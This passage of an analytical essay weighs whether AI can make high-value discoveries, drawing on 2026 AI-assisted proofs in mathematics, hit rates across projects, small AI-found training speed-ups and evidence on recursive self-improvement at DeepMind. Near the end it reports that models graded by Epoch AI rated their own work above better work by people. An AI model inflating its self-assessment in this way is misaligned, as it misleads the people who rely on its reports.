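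Henry Yuen gives a similar account of an earlier result in his own field. In 2016 he had proved that the chance of winning many copies of a quantum game at once falls as the number of copies grows, and he suspected that it falls much faster than he could show. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he writes that an OpenAI model started from his paper and got past its limits with tricks that specialists in two other fields probably knew "in some collective fashion".

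Few people know all those fields well, because each takes years to learn. People therefore had trouble finding the combination, even though all its parts were public. A model trained on the literature of every field can combine them much more easily. Some problems that are hard for people are thus easier for AI, which may explain why old problems in crowded fields were solved so suddenly.

Experts don't always agree on what counts as new. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a 1946 claim about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. The Decoder quotes the number theorist Arul Shankar as concluding that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas", while Thomas Bloom cautioned that the proof offers nothing fundamentally new in geometry. According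 to Quanta Magazine, people substantially improved the result within weeks.

The quasi-Riemann proof was composed, in the terms Jaffe and Sherburn used for experiments, whereas the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is the clearest example of an invention. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years, and *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the messages she sent on first reading the paper. She thought it was too badly written for anyone to read without AI help, but said that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy to test it for errors, and the proof used neither of the two codes she would have expected.

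Mathematicians can't yet say how novel the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis is. A few days after the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

AI also seems to benefit from trying what people think will fail. Most mathematicians believed Erdős's conjecture, so few looked for a counterexample. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Jacob Tsimerman as saying that AI systems can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians without getting overwhelmed. Other results also went against expectations. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a certain kind of outside help would let a quantum computer carry out any operation efficiently. Most researchers expected the answer to be no, but OpenAI's October release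 included a proof that it is yes.

This kind of persistence doesn't require rare insight. But mathematicians have limited time, so an approach that looks tedious and unpromising can go untried for decades, even if many of them could have carried it out.

### What the hit rates show

Most attempts failed, as they would in the model of research as random draws. Four projects give rough hit rates.

| Project | Problems tried | Successes | Hit rate |
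|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 67 | 23 small improvements | 34% |
| Gemini on Erdős's problems, early 2026 | about 700 | 13 solutions | 2% |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | about 500 (rumoured) | 10 solutions or advances | 2% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 | about 234 full solutions | 6% |

The first row concerns AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs by repeatedly varying them and selecting among the variants. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve also matched the best known result on 36 other problems. One of the mathematicians involved thought an expert could have reached any one of the results in a few months. For the second row, Clark writes in *Import AI 455* that the mathematicians who ran the project considered only one of the 13 solutions interesting.

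The third row is the least certain. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many problems it had tried without success. The figure of 500 is a rumour that theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on in a social media post.

The rows differ too much in their problems and standards to show a trend, but they do show why a list of successes can mislead. Someone who saw only OpenAI's ten results from the summer might think the model could solve most problems of that kind.

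The hit rate from one round also can't show how much of the success was luck, because chance and a fixed set of solvable problems can produce the same rate. If each attempt in October had the same independent 6% chance of success, a second round on the unsolved problems would solve about 220 more, and a third about 207. But if the model could solve 234 problems every time and the others never, a second round would solve none.

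Yuen's experience suggests that the AI model's ability matters a good deal. About a month before OpenAI's result, he tried an older model, GPT-5.5, on his problem, and it made little progress. This is one case, and he may not have tried very hard, but it is closer to the apple-picking model, in which a taller robot reaches apples that a shorter one would miss however often it tried.

The most valuable results also took more than a single low-compute attempt. OpenAI said that the quasi-Riemann proof didn't come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more computing than the others. The full Riemann proof took weeks of work with a specialist. So the value of these results may have been somewhat related to their difficulty, but they were still within AI's reach.

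### Problems that people had chosen

People had already decided that all these problems were worth solving, which gave AI an advantage. Mathematicians spent decades working out which questions matter, and Hilbert, Erdős and others left lists of them. Solving such a question doesn't require the ability to recognise its value.

The results refute the broad claim that AI can't produce ideas of the highest value, but they don't refute everyone who comes close to making the rare-ability argument. Iyer and a co-author made an exception for fields such as mathematics where a machine can check the answer. Wolf thought the important skill was asking the right questions, and in these cases people asked them.

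A long proof also involves many smaller choices of what to try, and some intermediate results turn out to be valuable themselves. In early 2026 Tao said that AI tools were "really bad at creating partial progress" (quoted by Cunningham and Shetty). But that summer Claude's failed attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis produced a better bound as a by-product. In OpenAI's October release, four other papers cite the quasi-Riemann paper, and the proof about Hilbert's tenth problem relies on two other new results. OpenAI's model answered the version of that problem about whether any method can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. People had tried to solve it by defining the whole numbers within the fractions in a particular way, which the model's proof avoids.

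So AI can choose useful steps on the way to a known goal. It is less clear whether it could have proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859, when nobody had identified the question as important. Moshkovitz imagines a future in which AI can check and carry out people's ideas, and calls it "heavenly if you have vision/creative ideas." People would still come up with the ideas, which is the part of research that Wolf has in mind.

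The proofs' value also depends on what people can do with them. Mathematicians had worked out in hundreds of papers what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true, and those consequences are now certain. But De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people understanding, which these proofs have so far failed to do. Alpöge's proof would run to about 60,000 pages if written out, though he bets that most of it is unnecessary.

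Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to digest the ideas. If a proof's value lies mostly in its methods, most of that value is still to come, and people with time to read are now the scarce resource. AI can help with the reading too. Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's model Astra to state the main claims about one part of the Unique Games proof, and it gathered them from across the paper.

### Small improvements to AI

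AI's discoveries in AI research have been much more modest. In March 2026 Karpathy ran an experiment called autoresearch, in which an agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Each trial took about five minutes on one graphics processor. Over two days, the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut about 11% off the training time needed to match GPT-2.

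That is a hit rate of 3% and an average gain of 0.6% per change. The agent mostly adjusted numerical settings. One kind of successful change was a new random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. A new seed isn't a better method, so any gain from it was luck. Karpathy said this was not ground-breaking research "(yet)", but also that he hadn't found these improvements when he worked on the program by hand.

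As of April 2026, the nanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, had marked four improvements as made with the help of AI systems. One replaced slow loops with faster library calls and cut training time by about 1.2%. Another combined two operations on the graphics processor and saved about 0.9%. It would take about 24 successive savings of 1% to match the 21% that people saved with the training algorithm Muon.

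Muon came early, when a run still took 31 minutes and there was more time to save. But the average record across the whole competition cut the time by about 4%, so these AI contributions were small even by that standard. Unlike Muon, a setting that suits one small model may also be useless in larger ones.

These figures are from the spring, and AI systems have improved a lot since then. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports a test in which the company's models speed up a small training program. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. But the models start from unoptimised code, so the test measures how quickly they find easy improvements rather than how difficult an improvement they can find.

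Easy discoveries can still be valuable. Cunningham and Shetty mention that AlphaEvolve found a better way of scheduling work in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing power, a small share of a very large total.

Clark uses such cases to argue that AI can automate its own development without having radical ideas. He accepts that AI couldn't yet produce such ideas when he was writing, in May 2026. But he thinks AI research is mostly making systems larger, seeing what breaks and repairing it. He thinks there is at least a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. So he accepts much of step 3 but rejects step 4.

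Clark recognises that the Transformer is the main difficulty for his argument, because it was one of a few ideas that contributed far more than routine engineering. He also says that if AI could do only the engineering, progress would continue but might be slower than if people or machines kept finding such ideas.

### Whether AI research has sped up

If automating ordinary research speeds up progress, companies that have automated a lot of it should be progressing faster. Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but the company's internal measure of model capability kept rising at the same rate. DeepMind attributed one new model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

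This is the most direct evidence for step 4 so far, but it doesn't show that a lack of rare ability was the reason. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes at DeepMind. If they spent as long as before on each of those and no time on the rest, they would complete only about 14% more changes in the same time. Most of that steering is presumably ordinary engineering. DeepMind gave credit to compute, which also suggests that writing code was not what limited its progress.

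A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, sounded more optimistic. He said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, had been a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep progressing at the same rate. AI's contribution may also have grown since the October report, and a company's leaders have reasons to describe its progress favourably.

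In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its ordinary work as a research organisation and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On research tasks, the models tended to recycle existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss which findings mattered most. They also rated their own work above better work by people.

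In 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, while the best public models were still worse than a good employee at choosing what to put in a report. Many people could have met Epoch AI's standard for those reports. The rare-ability argument assumes the opposite order, with AI mastering such ordinary work first and making great discoveries last, if ever. A computer can check a proof line by line, but someone at Epoch AI had to read the reports to judge them.
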